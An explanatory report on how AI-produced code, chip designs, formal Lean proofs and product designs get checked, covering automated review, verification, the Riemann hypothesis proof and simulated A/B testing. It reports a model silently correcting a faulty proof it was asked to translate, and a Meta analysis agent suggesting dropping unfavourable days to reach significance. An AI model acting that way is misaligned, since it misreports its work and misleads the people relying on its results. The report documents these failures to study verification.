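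A change that passes merges into the main code after a delay, during which a person can still stop it. Code written by people must meet a stricter standard, and by default only the safest 5% qualifies. When a change qualifies, its author may release it immediately and have a colleague review it later, or skip human review if it passes a further check.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Developers reversed the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and production incidents were a fiftieth as common. The median time in review was 35% shorter than for changes that people reviewed. Adams and colleagues also report that the median time from submission to completion fell by "over 330%", which is impossible because a fall can't exceed 100%. They may mean that human-reviewed changes took three or four times as long.

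Meta chose these changes for being safe, so their low rates of reversals and incidents don't show that RADAR reviews as well as people do. Adams and colleagues describe a setting of the risk model that flags 10% of all changes, including 60% of those that cause incidents. At that setting, a flagged change is 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, whoever reviews it. This selection could therefore account for much of the difference in incidents. Sending a random sample of eligible changes to human reviewers would show how much. Domain experts examined the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them.

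Even so, RADAR shows that a company can remove hundreds of thousands of changes from its reviewers' queue without an obvious rise in harm. Reviewers probably save less time than one would expect from that number, since easy changes take the least time to review.

### A healthcare platform built and checked by agents

Ferris and Bonilla studied a case that involved much less human expertise. A woman without formal training in software engineering used coding agents to build the platform a healthcare practice uses for scheduling, payroll and note-taking. She couldn't usefully read the code, so she built up other checks over time. One agent wrote each change, the project's tests ran, and another agent reviewed the result without seeing the first agent's conversation. She then tried the feature on a private copy of the system and decided whether to release it. For hard decisions, she put the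 same question to models from three companies.

Her rule was "I don't trust a test just because it passes." She had the system recreate specific failures to see whether the matching test would fail. When a problem turned out to be real, agents searched for similar ones elsewhere and added tests for them.

Ferris and Bonilla compared the resulting checks with four outside lists of security requirements. Nobody had consulted these lists when creating the checks, which covered 69 of the 84 items. This is impressive for someone with no training, but a check for a problem doesn't necessarily work, and Ferris and Bonilla didn't count how many faults the checks caught or missed.

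It does describe several failures of the checks themselves. Monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running without reporting an error. A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had returned a result, so it would show 100% if ten out of a hundred checks returned nothing and the other ninety passed. In the worst incident, a monitor misclassified a long-running job as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform.

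The operator could judge a booking page by using it, so the clearest failures were in things she couldn't see. Adding another agent to watch the monitors would give her one more report whose accuracy she couldn't judge. The reviewing agents were Claude models, like the agent that wrote the code, so they may have missed the same problems it did. One platform isn't enough to tell how common such failures are, but none of the failures here required bad code in the features that patients and staff used.

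### What happened in chip design

Chip designers went through a similar change decades earlier. Synthesis tools let them describe what a circuit should do and have software work out the arrangement of logic gates. *Design* (2001), from the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, estimated that designing a chip for a handheld computer cost about $15 million and would have cost $342 million without the improvements in tools and methods since 1993. By then verification had become the largest cost in design, and the most complex projects had two or three verification engineers for every designer.

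The roadmap gave two reasons. Tools for the other steps had improved enormously, "leaving verification as the bottleneck". Chips were also becoming more complex, and the work of checking them grew faster than their size. Doubling the size of a chip can square the number of states to check. A circuit with 20 one-bit memory cells can be in about a million states, and one with 40 can be in about a trillion.

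Siemens, which sells chip-design software, has surveyed the industry with Wilson Research Group since 2007. It found that verification took 55% of project time in 2016, about the same as in 2012 and 2014. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) still puts it at roughly half. The share stayed steady while projects added many verification engineers. Their number per project grew by 6.2% a year between 2007 and 2022, compared with 2.7% for designers, according to *Part 8* of Siemens' 2022 results. By 2022 the two groups were about equal in size and designers spent 49% of their own time on verification, so verification took about three-quarters of the engineers' combined time.

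The growth in both groups suggests that automation alone can't explain the trend. Over those 15 years, the number of designers rose by about half, and the number of verification engineers rose about two and a half times. If better tools had only made the same chips cheaper to design, projects would have needed fewer designers. The chips must also have become more complex, and automation probably contributed to that by letting companies afford to design far more complicated ones.

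For a long time the extra checking kept up. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* says the share of projects whose first manufactured chip worked well enough for production stayed fairly stable for most of 20 years. SemiWiki reports a share of about 30% in 2016 and, in *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*, 24% in 2022. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that it then fell to 14.4% in 2024 and 5% in 2026.

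Part of the fall after 2022 may come from a change in the survey. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that the organisers began recruiting participants differently in 2024, so earlier figures aren't directly comparable. This change doesn't affect the fall from 14.4% to 5%, though the 2026 figure comes from a survey with only 320 participants who worked on such chips.

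Synthesis tools had been in use for decades by then, so they are unlikely to have caused a sudden decline. Siemens points to chips that combine many processors with software, security and safety functions, though it doesn't name a single cause. Such chips can fail as a whole even when every part works. Inexperience is another possible cause. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports that the decline to 2024 was especially sharp among carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that used to buy their chips and now design their own.

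AI has also begun to help with this checking. Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* found that 82.8% of participants used it beyond pilot projects, mostly for debugging, writing tests and measuring how much the tests cover, but only 9.0% had integrated it broadly. If software develops the same way, people will ask for more complicated products as code gets easier to produce, and checking will get harder even as the tools improve. A clinic that can have a booking app in a day may soon want one that also handles prescriptions, insurance and reminders, and somebody will have to check how they all work together.

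## Formal proof in mathematics and software

Tests and reviewers can both miss faults. A formal proof covers all inputs at once, and checking it takes almost no human effort because it is written so that a computer program can check every step. AI systems now produce such proofs in large numbers, so mathematics shows what happens to a field when checking becomes this easy.

### How Lean checks a proof

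Most mathematicians who write formal proofs use Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. A user states a theorem in terms of precise definitions and supplies a proof. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems or a few axioms. To check that 2 + 2 = 4, for instance, the kernel unfolds the definitions of 2, 4 and addition until both sides are the fourth number after zero. A hard theorem may need millions of steps, but each is about as simple.

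Nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. As de Moura explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), the kernel has to reject a bad proof on its own, even one designed to get past it. An AI system can therefore fail many times, and only the proof it finally submits matters.

But the kernel is itself software and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. The kernel accepted it because of a bug, and a week-old version of a second, independently written kernel accepted it because of a different bug. The Lean team had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

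Lean now comes with four additional kernels, the programs that check proofs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude, under heavy supervision from the Lean developer Joachim Breitner, wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved that it cannot accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent. A false proof would have to get past all of these kernels, so a badly chosen theorem is now a more likely source of error than a faulty kernel.

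### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a sorting program works, and writes this specification:

for every list x, the items of sort(x) are in increasing order.

If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, since an empty list has nothing out of order. Lean would accept a proof that it does. The programmer might then add that the output must be as long as the input and contain the same values, but a program could still turn [2, 2, 3] into [2, 3, 3]. The correct condition is that each value appears as many times in the output as in the input.

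The two conditions together leave only one possible answer for whole numbers, but they can leave several for the clinic's waiting list. A program that sorts patients by urgency could have a flawless proof that it meets both conditions and still put someone who has waited since March behind an equally urgent patient who joined yesterday.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example of a misstated theorem in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number of at least 3. A Lean version about "natural numbers" can look right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would be found quickly because nobody could prove the theorem, but a mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove would not be exposed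 that way. Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, wrote small files in which altered definitions or types let claims such as 2 + 2 = 5 pass every kernel, and only reading the definitions exposed the trick.

Reading the definitions behind a formal statement can be a lot of work. According to Buzzard, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code. The AI company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the definitions behind its statement fill about 5,600 lines. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all of those definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because a list with a wrong group in it would make the theorem false.

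People can also misread what a Lean proof establishes about the paper it accompanies. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof relied on the incorrect factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. The model was supposed to translate this argument into Lean, but it silently corrected the factorisation and returned a valid proof.

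Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result needs five. The main theorem is still proved, but a mathematician who cites the lemma from the paper is relying on a bound Lean hasn't checked.

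### The Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 avoided most of these difficulties, because the statement is short and people had written it in Lean before anyone had a proof. The hypothesis states that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The function's zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe how they added the statement to Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*.

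Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on November 20 that he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean with no readable paper. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge posted a short note on the argument, but an expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that it "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously.

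A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct and answered four questions that Buzzard had recommended asking about any AI-written proof.

| Question | How the communities answered it |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement the right one? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's version |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it |
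| Does it prove exactly that statement? | Two programs compared its theorem with Mathlib's |
| Is every step valid? | Several kernels checked an exported copy of the proof |

Only the first question required people to think about mathematics, and they had done so before the proof existed.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the results depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for a family of related functions, and he explains on his site why the five theorems in the Lean code state what mathematicians mean by the two hypotheses.

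On November 25 Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of the original length. Rubinstein's computers took five hours to run six kernels on it, and all six accepted it.

Nobody has checked the whole argument by hand. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it rests on 13 unproved hypotheses, and some of its inputs come directly from the Lean code. An online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), maps 14 components of the argument and locates the difficulty in one estimate about prime numbers. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. More kernels or faster computers would have brought the certification forward by a few hours, but they would do little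 to speed up the work of distilling the ideas.

### Truth without understanding

Whether human understanding becomes the bottleneck depends on what mathematics is for. Many published theorems begin "Assume the Riemann hypothesis." A correct proof of the hypothesis would let mathematicians drop that assumption, even if nobody could follow the proof.

De Toffoli and Duede reply in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share and understand. This is partly a dispute about the word "proof". Aaronson makes a more practical point in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), written after OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on October 6. He argues that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in those results, they could use them in many new ways, some of practical value. He acknowledges that the understanding could be left to AI as well. If AI systems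 can build on results that no person has understood, human understanding may still be valuable for its own sake, but it won't limit the number of new theorems.

The October release also shows that checks aren't always done, even when they are inexpensive. It contained 722 papers, and OpenAI's models worked for an average of three hours on each result. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

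A month later, Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet gone through his four questions for many of the papers, though nothing prevented it and he had no reason to expect failures. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main result. Dozens of people volunteered to check the Riemann hypothesis result within a day because so many people wanted to know the answer. Few people are that curious about the other results, so those got little attention even where checking them took little effort.

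AI work in mathematics is not yet constrained by a lack of questions. OpenAI gave its models about 4,000 open problems, and they produced results on 372 of them. But mathematicians had accumulated those problems over decades, and the release doesn't show whether AI can find new questions worth asking.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and five other mathematicians who work with formal proofs argue that a formal proof has little value if nobody uses it. In February, the company Math, Inc. used AI to complete a formal proof about sphere packing that a group of mathematicians was already working on. The group found that cleaning up the AI-generated code was more trouble than rewriting it, although AI helped with the rewriting. Avigad and colleagues also describe most of the papers in the October release as impenetrable.

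People can understand some AI proofs quickly. The October release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had worked through it by October 19. Avigad and colleagues also praise OpenAI's work on the unit distance conjecture and Anthropic's on the zeros of the zeta function, which other mathematicians then built on. The delay therefore depends partly on how carefully AI companies explain their proofs. AI can also help simplify proofs, as the 76,000-line proof shows, but people can't necessarily learn from a shorter Lean file.

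### Referees and credit

A referee for a mathematics journal traditionally judges whether a paper is correct, new, interesting and readable. Lean can do much of the checking for correctness. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes using AI and Lean to verify his own papers, and gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow.

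AI can also speed up refereeing without Lean. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. According to Torres, about eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models. But finding a gap is easier than establishing that there are none, which a referee has to do before accepting a paper.

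Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral researcher in Montreal, believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He doesn't think he knows a result is true until he has studied it. Mathematicians have always relied on theorems they haven't checked themselves, but a theorem's author could normally answer questions about it.

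That is harder when a paper has no human author. OpenAI lists itself as the author of its October papers, and Anthropic has listed Claude. David Holmes, a mathematician at Leiden, told Quanta Magazine that authorship used to mean several things at once, including having the idea, taking responsibility for mistakes and being able to answer further questions. Hexagon, a new website for mathematics papers, requires contributors to disclose how much of the text they understand.

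Credit is a separate problem, both for earlier ideas and for explaining AI proofs. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognises one of his favourite techniques, and two papers that use it, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. He was stunned rather than resentful. A mathematician who spends a year explaining an AI proof may get little credit if the profession mainly rewards new theorems.

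The number of people who could do this work may also shrink. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs, almost all before the October release. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. The respondents chose to take part, so they may be more worried than their colleagues.

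### Programs with proofs

Mathematicians have studied the statement of the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, but a new program needs a new specification, which usually nobody has studied before.

Before AI, formal proofs took so much work that few people worried about how long the specification took to write. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of C code. Its developers reported in 2009 that the proof of its correctness ran to about 200,000 lines and took some 20 person-years. They had written the top-level specification in about four person-months, less than 2% of that time. In mathematics, Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, also took about 20 person-years and ran to 500,000 lines. This year Anthropic's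 AI wrote a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

If AI did all the proving for a project like seL4, the four months of specification would become a large part of the remaining work. Benchmarks from 2025 suggested that AI could not yet do this. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, models received formal specifications and had to write programs with proofs. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving, but on only 27% in Lean. On another benchmark, Verina, the best model wrote a sound and complete specification for about half of the tasks and a valid proof for fewer than 4%.

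Those figures are out of date, particularly the ones for Lean proofs. Con-leche is a more recent example, and a demanding one, since it is a working program with a proof about everything it accepts. It can also check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. But the project had unusual advantages, since logicians had already worked out what it means for a kernel to be consistent, and an expert supervised the work closely. One example is also not enough to estimate a success rate.

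Even a verified program depends on things outside its proof. A compiler bug could still make con-leche misbehave, so Breitner used AI to translate the program into a second language and prove that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. Amazon takes a different approach with Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what. According to Lean's website, Amazon proves security properties of a model of Cedar written in Lean, then runs the model and the production code on the same inputs to see whether they agree. The proofs cover every case for the model, but Amazon relies on ordinary tests to check that the software customers use matches it.

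### What a theorem can't settle

Some goals are hard to state formally because people disagree about them. Suppose 100 patients want a clinic's 50 available appointments, and 60 use the app while 40 telephone. If the app opens before the phone lines, a first-come, first-served rule gives all 50 appointments to app users. A lottery would give them about 30 and the callers about 20. A programmer could use Lean to prove that a program follows either rule. Both rules are fair in some sense, and a proof can't show which one the clinic should choose.

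Usefulness is also difficult to prove, because the app's effect on telephone calls depends on what patients do. A proof could at most show that the app will reduce calls under certain assumptions about patients' behaviour, and those assumptions would need testing.

Safety properties can be formally proved, but only under assumptions about the world outside the software. Engineers could use Lean to prove that a clinic's booking app never gives one slot to two patients, provided the database works and every booking goes through the app. If a receptionist writes a booking only in a paper diary, two patients could arrive for the same slot even though the proof is still valid. The proof of the seL4 operating system kernel also relied on assumptions of this kind, including that the hardware worked correctly. A small system in a controlled setting may need only a few such assumptions, which engineers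 can check.

A proof might establish that the program confining an AI agent blocks every network connection, if the hardware behaves as assumed. But nobody has the formal definition of harm needed to prove that an agent with internet access will do none. That definition would have to cover everything the agent might encounter, including people and software that nobody described in advance.

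## Testing designs with users

To find out whether a booking app reduces telephone calls, the clinic has to test it, or at least a rough version, with some patients. AI can produce the rough version in an hour, but it doesn't increase the number of patients available for testing.

### What inspection misses

The cheapest way to look for faults in a design is inspection, in which an expert checks the screens against a list of usability principles. AI finds many faults this way. In *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (2025), it found 73% of the usability issues in one app and 77% in another, more than five experts found together, but it also reported more issues that weren't real problems. *Can GPT-4o Evaluate Usability Like Human Experts?* (2025) counted 27 such false alarms in its trial. For example, GPT-4o reported that a system gave no feedback after certain actions, but the feedback appeared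 when the researchers used the system.

An inspector judges a design by general principles, but many failures depend on what particular people know, want and expect. Teams have three main ways to find that out.

In an interview, a researcher asks people about their habits and problems, often before there is anything to show them. A patient might explain that she phones because she isn't sure whether her cough needs a doctor. She would keep phoning even if the booking app were perfect. Interviews are less reliable about the future because people often misjudge whether they would use something.

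In an observed task, the researcher gives someone a prototype and a job, such as moving an appointment to next week, and watches without helping. A few participants can expose a serious fault. If a confusing label causes one patient in three to fail the task, the chance that at least one of five participants fails because of it is 1 − (2/3)^5, or about 87%. For a fault that affects one patient in fifty, the chance is only about 10%.

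In an A/B test, a live site shows each visitor one of two versions at random and records what the visitor does. The test can measure differences far too small for an observer to notice, but it doesn't show why they occur, and it needs a lot of visitors.

### How many visitors a test needs

Suppose 5% of visitors to a site sign up, and the team hopes a new design will raise this to 5.5%. A common rule of thumb for the number of people who must see each version is

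n ≈ 16 · variance / effect².

For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 here. The effect is 0.005, so n is 16 × 0.0475 / 0.000025, or 30,400. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up. Using 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the versions are equally good, and using 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the size the team hopes for.

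Testing two versions requires 60,800 people. A site with 10,000 visitors a day can finish a test in about six days and run about 60 a year, one after another. If the clinic's app had 200 visitors a day, one test would take ten months.

Producing designs faster does not change this formula. A team that used to produce 60 designs a year and now produces 600 can still test only 60 with the same number of visitors. If one design in ten is a real improvement, the 60 tests will include about six improvements, the same as before. The other 540 designs help only if the team can tell before testing which designs are more likely to be improvements.

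A test needs a quarter as many people to detect an effect twice as large, so a site with few visitors is better off testing bold changes than small ones.

Stopping a test early can produce a statistically significant result that is probably false. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) discusses a published test in which a new page supposedly raised conversions by 337%. Only 157 people had seen either version, with 12 conversions on the new page and 3 on the old. The p-value was a convincing 0.009, but Kohavi and colleagues estimate that the test had only about a 3% chance of detecting a realistic effect. Even if a third of the ideas a company tests are good, a significant improvement in a test this weak is false about 63% of the time. In a test of the proper size, that figure is 22%, even if only one idea in ten is good.

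AI can make this problem worse by making analysis quick and easy. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta's staff interpret A/B tests. The agent once took ten minutes to trace a strange result to double-counting, a task that would otherwise have taken a day. But some users asked it questions such as "Is there any 7-day period where [treatment group] is stat-sig?", and in some sessions the agent itself suggested dropping unfavourable days. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% significance level and no real effect, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Meta now audits sessions for such searches and wants teams to base launches on criteria they set before the test. More than half of the agent's 97 built-in procedures help check whether a result can be trusted.

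### Running tests at the same time

A site can run several tests at once by randomly assigning each visitor separately in each test. Half of the people who see each search page, new or old, will then also see the new reminder text. The reminder text affects both groups equally, so the comparison between search pages stays fair. Running ten tests at a time would let the site with 10,000 daily visitors complete about 600 a year instead of 60.

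Large technology companies already run overlapping tests. Spotify's *metric interaction effects* reports more than 10,000 experiments a year by over 300 teams. Tests can overlap as long as they don't interact, meaning that one change doesn't alter the effect of another. Microsoft's *A/B Interactions* gives an example of an interaction. One test turns an advertisement's text red, another turns its background red, and visitors who get both can't read the text.

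Such cases seem to be rare. Microsoft checked every pair of tests that ran on a single day in each of four products. It found no sign of interactions in three of the products, and in the fourth it found them in about 1 in 50,000 combinations of test pair and metric. It may have missed small interactions, but these seldom change a launch decision.

Interactions are more likely when tests change the same screen. Hosseini (2026), in *Multi-Experiment Analysis*, describes a LinkedIn team that was testing a new page layout and new text on the same page. Analysed alone, the best layout raised conversions by 26.2%. That figure averaged over visitors who saw five different versions of the text, a mixture that would end with the tests. Among people with the old text, the layout's effect was 48.6%. Combining it with the best new text raised conversions by 96%, and the team launched that pair. (LinkedIn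 transformed the metric for confidentiality, so the sizes are only indicative.)

Overlapping tests therefore helps most when a company's ideas are spread across its product. It doesn't help a team whose AI tool has drawn ten versions of one booking page, because each visitor can see only one of them. Testing all ten against the current page would take 11 × 30,400 people, or more than a month at 10,000 visitors a day, even before correcting for the ten comparisons. Overlapping also doesn't shorten any single test, so the clinic would still wait ten months for its first result.

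### What designers do with the extra prototypes

AI helps people produce more prototypes. In a trial for *AI Prototyper* (2026), eleven computing students had 45 minutes to design up to four mobile screens each. The five with the AI tool finished all 20 of their screens, while the six without it finished 13 of 24. The trial did not measure how long the screens would take to refine or whether they worked for users.

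In *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2025), 22 designers, engineers, managers and researchers described how they use AI coding tools. They said their work had shifted towards functional prototypes, which they could build and revise quickly. They also reported time spent debugging, trouble making small adjustments, and "pseudo productivity". Li, Hou and colleagues see a tension between building a design quickly and thinking about whether it is the right thing to build.

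A working prototype should make user tests more informative, because a participant can try to book. *Rethinking the UI of GenUI* (2026) points out that the accepted wisdom on prototyping dates from a time when realistic prototypes were expensive. But none of these studies counts the prototypes teams showed to users, or checks whether having more options led to a better choice. The 22 interviews and eleven students are also very thin evidence compared with the research on software, which includes Demirer and colleagues' data on more than 100,000 developers. A company could produce better evidence by counting its user sessions per launched feature before and after its designers adopted AI.

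The evidence that AI makes ideas more alike is better. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared product and business ideas from people with ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4. The AI ideas were less varied in all five datasets, by amounts ranging from small to very large. In *Usable but Conventional* (2026), people rated interface prototypes made by humans and by AI. The AI prototypes tended to follow conventional patterns and scored lower for enjoyment and stimulation. A clinic may not mind a conventional calendar, since patients who already know how one works will find it easy to use.

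However, similar designs are harder to tell apart in a test. If two versions differ by 0.25 percentage points instead of 0.5, each needs four times as many visitors, and the site can run about 15 tests a year instead of 60. A designer who asks for ten variations on a page may get ten that are too similar to rank with the number of visitors the site has.

*Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) found that people whose AI asked them questions came up with more varied ideas than those whose AI led and produced ideas in one go. The first group's ideas were also more varied after the conversation than before it.

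### Replacing participants with a model

If visitors are scarce, a team could ask a language model to simulate them. *What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) tested this on twelve real studies with 3,431 participants, who looked at a picture of a screen and clicked where they would go first to complete a task. GPT-4.1 got the same tasks and pictures, a description of the participants, and a list of the places it could click.

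The model's most popular choice matched that of real participants in 71% of the 45 tasks, but the full pattern of clicks differed significantly in 53%. Real participants clicked an average of nine different places per task and simulated ones about five, because the model usually gave nearly all its clicks to one place whose label was related to the wording of the task.

Designers often learn most from the clicks that participants made but the model didn't. Some participants misunderstood a label, clicked a banner that looked like a button, or gave up and went to the contact page. In follow-up answers, they mentioned options they had considered and words they had been looking for. The model's comments were more generic, such as complaints about small text.

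GPT-5.2 did not do meaningfully better, with or without step-by-step reasoning, and more detailed descriptions of the participants did not meaningfully improve the results either. The study predates GPT-6, so current models may be more accurate. All three researchers work for UXtweak, whose research platform could lose business to simulated participants.

### Simulating whole A/B tests

Predicting which of two versions will win is easier than reproducing every click. *SimGym* (Li, Malik and colleagues, 2026), a study at Shopify, built simulated shoppers from records of what each shop's real visitors had looked at and bought. The simulated shoppers used page text and screenshots to browse both versions of the live shop in a web browser, then decided whether to put anything in the cart. They correctly predicted the direction of the change in real shoppers' behaviour in 77% of cases, in under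 an hour instead of several weeks. The researchers had selected redesigns with large visual differences and plenty of traffic, and excluded those where sales or price changes could have hidden the effect.

Benomar, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, showed pictures of Amazon marketing designs to 935 simulated customers. The model correctly predicted which version did better in 75% of the 20 tests that measured clicks and 80% of the 20 that measured subscriptions. These figures come from the most accurate of four prompt formats, in which the model received both versions together and rated each from 1 to 10. When it received each version separately, accuracy was 40–45%, no better than guessing. Accuracy on new tests would probably be lower than 75–80%, because Benomar and colleagues chose the best format using the same 40 tests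 on which they reported its accuracy, and had already removed tests with unclear results.

In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026), also at Amazon, included inconclusive tests. For each of 67 past comparisons, they built 1,000 simulated customers, each modelled on a real participant. The simulation got the direction right 70% of the time, compared with 57% for always guessing that the new version would win. Many of the real effects were so small that rerunning the experiments on real customers would give the same direction only 69% of the time. The simulation also favoured new versions, most of which had won, so part of its score may come from this bias. Hut and Masoero don't regard the 70% as clear evidence that the simulation can distinguish good designs from bad.

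The simulated customers also reacted much too strongly. When Hut and Masoero sorted results into launch, don't launch and unclear, the simulation agreed with the real test 41% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. They corrected much of the exaggeration by simulating a period before the test for which they knew what customers had done, and adjusting the model to match. On 16 tests, this reduced the squared error about 77-fold. This correction makes the predicted effects more realistic in size but doesn't necessarily make the simulation better at picking the winner.

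### When a simulation is enough

*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) notes that it remains unclear under what statistical conditions a model's answers reveal effects on people. An unreliable simulation can still be useful for deciding what to test, because a mistake at that stage does little harm.

The team with 600 designs has 60 real improvements among them and enough visitors for 60 tests. If it chooses designs at random, it will test about six improvements. Suppose a simulation approves 75% of the improvements and 25% of the rest. It passes 45 improvements and 135 other designs, so a quarter of the approved designs are improvements, and 60 tests drawn from them will include about 15. But if the simulation is biased toward novelty and approves half of the rest, only one in seven approved designs is an improvement, and the tests will include about nine. The filter's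 value depends heavily on how often it approves designs that don't help, and a high score on tests with clear winners is little evidence of that rate.

The same reasoning supports using simulated users to catch an unreadable button or rehearse the instructions for a session with real participants. *Sycamore* (2026) recommends them as a first pass and treats any need the model infers but no real user has mentioned as a hypothesis to check with people. Simulated users may also be good enough for choosing between two headlines when the clinic could easily change back.

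Simulated users are a poor basis for launching something hard to reverse, or for judging how a design treats people who rarely appear in the data. Li, Malik and colleagues based their simulated shoppers on records of people who reached the shop. A clinic that built simulated patients from its app's records would leave out everyone who had failed to register, and would probably conclude that registration was easy. When Benomar and colleagues tried a broader mix of customers, with less data on each, accuracy on the click tests fell from 75% to 60%, though 20 tests are too few to be sure of the difference. The clinic would learn more about why older patients keep phoning by spending an afternoon with five of them than by running a simulation.

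### More apps, but no more use

Public release is another test of an app. Demirer and colleagues, whose GitHub data showed releases rising far less than code, also counted new products in four software marketplaces. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 by April 2026. New Google Play apps, after a long decline to about 42,000 a month in January 2025, recovered to about 60,000. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

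Demirer and colleagues could measure use in three of the marketplaces, by ratings for iPhone apps and by downloads for Android apps and Chrome extensions. The total use of each month's new products in their first three months stayed roughly flat for iPhone and Android apps and kept falling for Chrome extensions. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%. Android had a smaller increase in apps with almost no users.

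Some of the additional apps may have succeeded even though a larger share of apps failed. If the number of new iPhone apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten would still rise by a third. But total use didn't grow, so any use the additional apps gained was offset by less use of other new apps.

New apps may be getting fewer users each because their quality is lower. AI lets people publish an app before they have tested it, polished it and found out who wants it, and it may also attract unpromising projects. The other explanation is that people have limited time for apps and search rankings have few top places, so even equally good new apps would get fewer users each. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right. Their data also end in early 2026, and good apps may need more than three months to find an audience.

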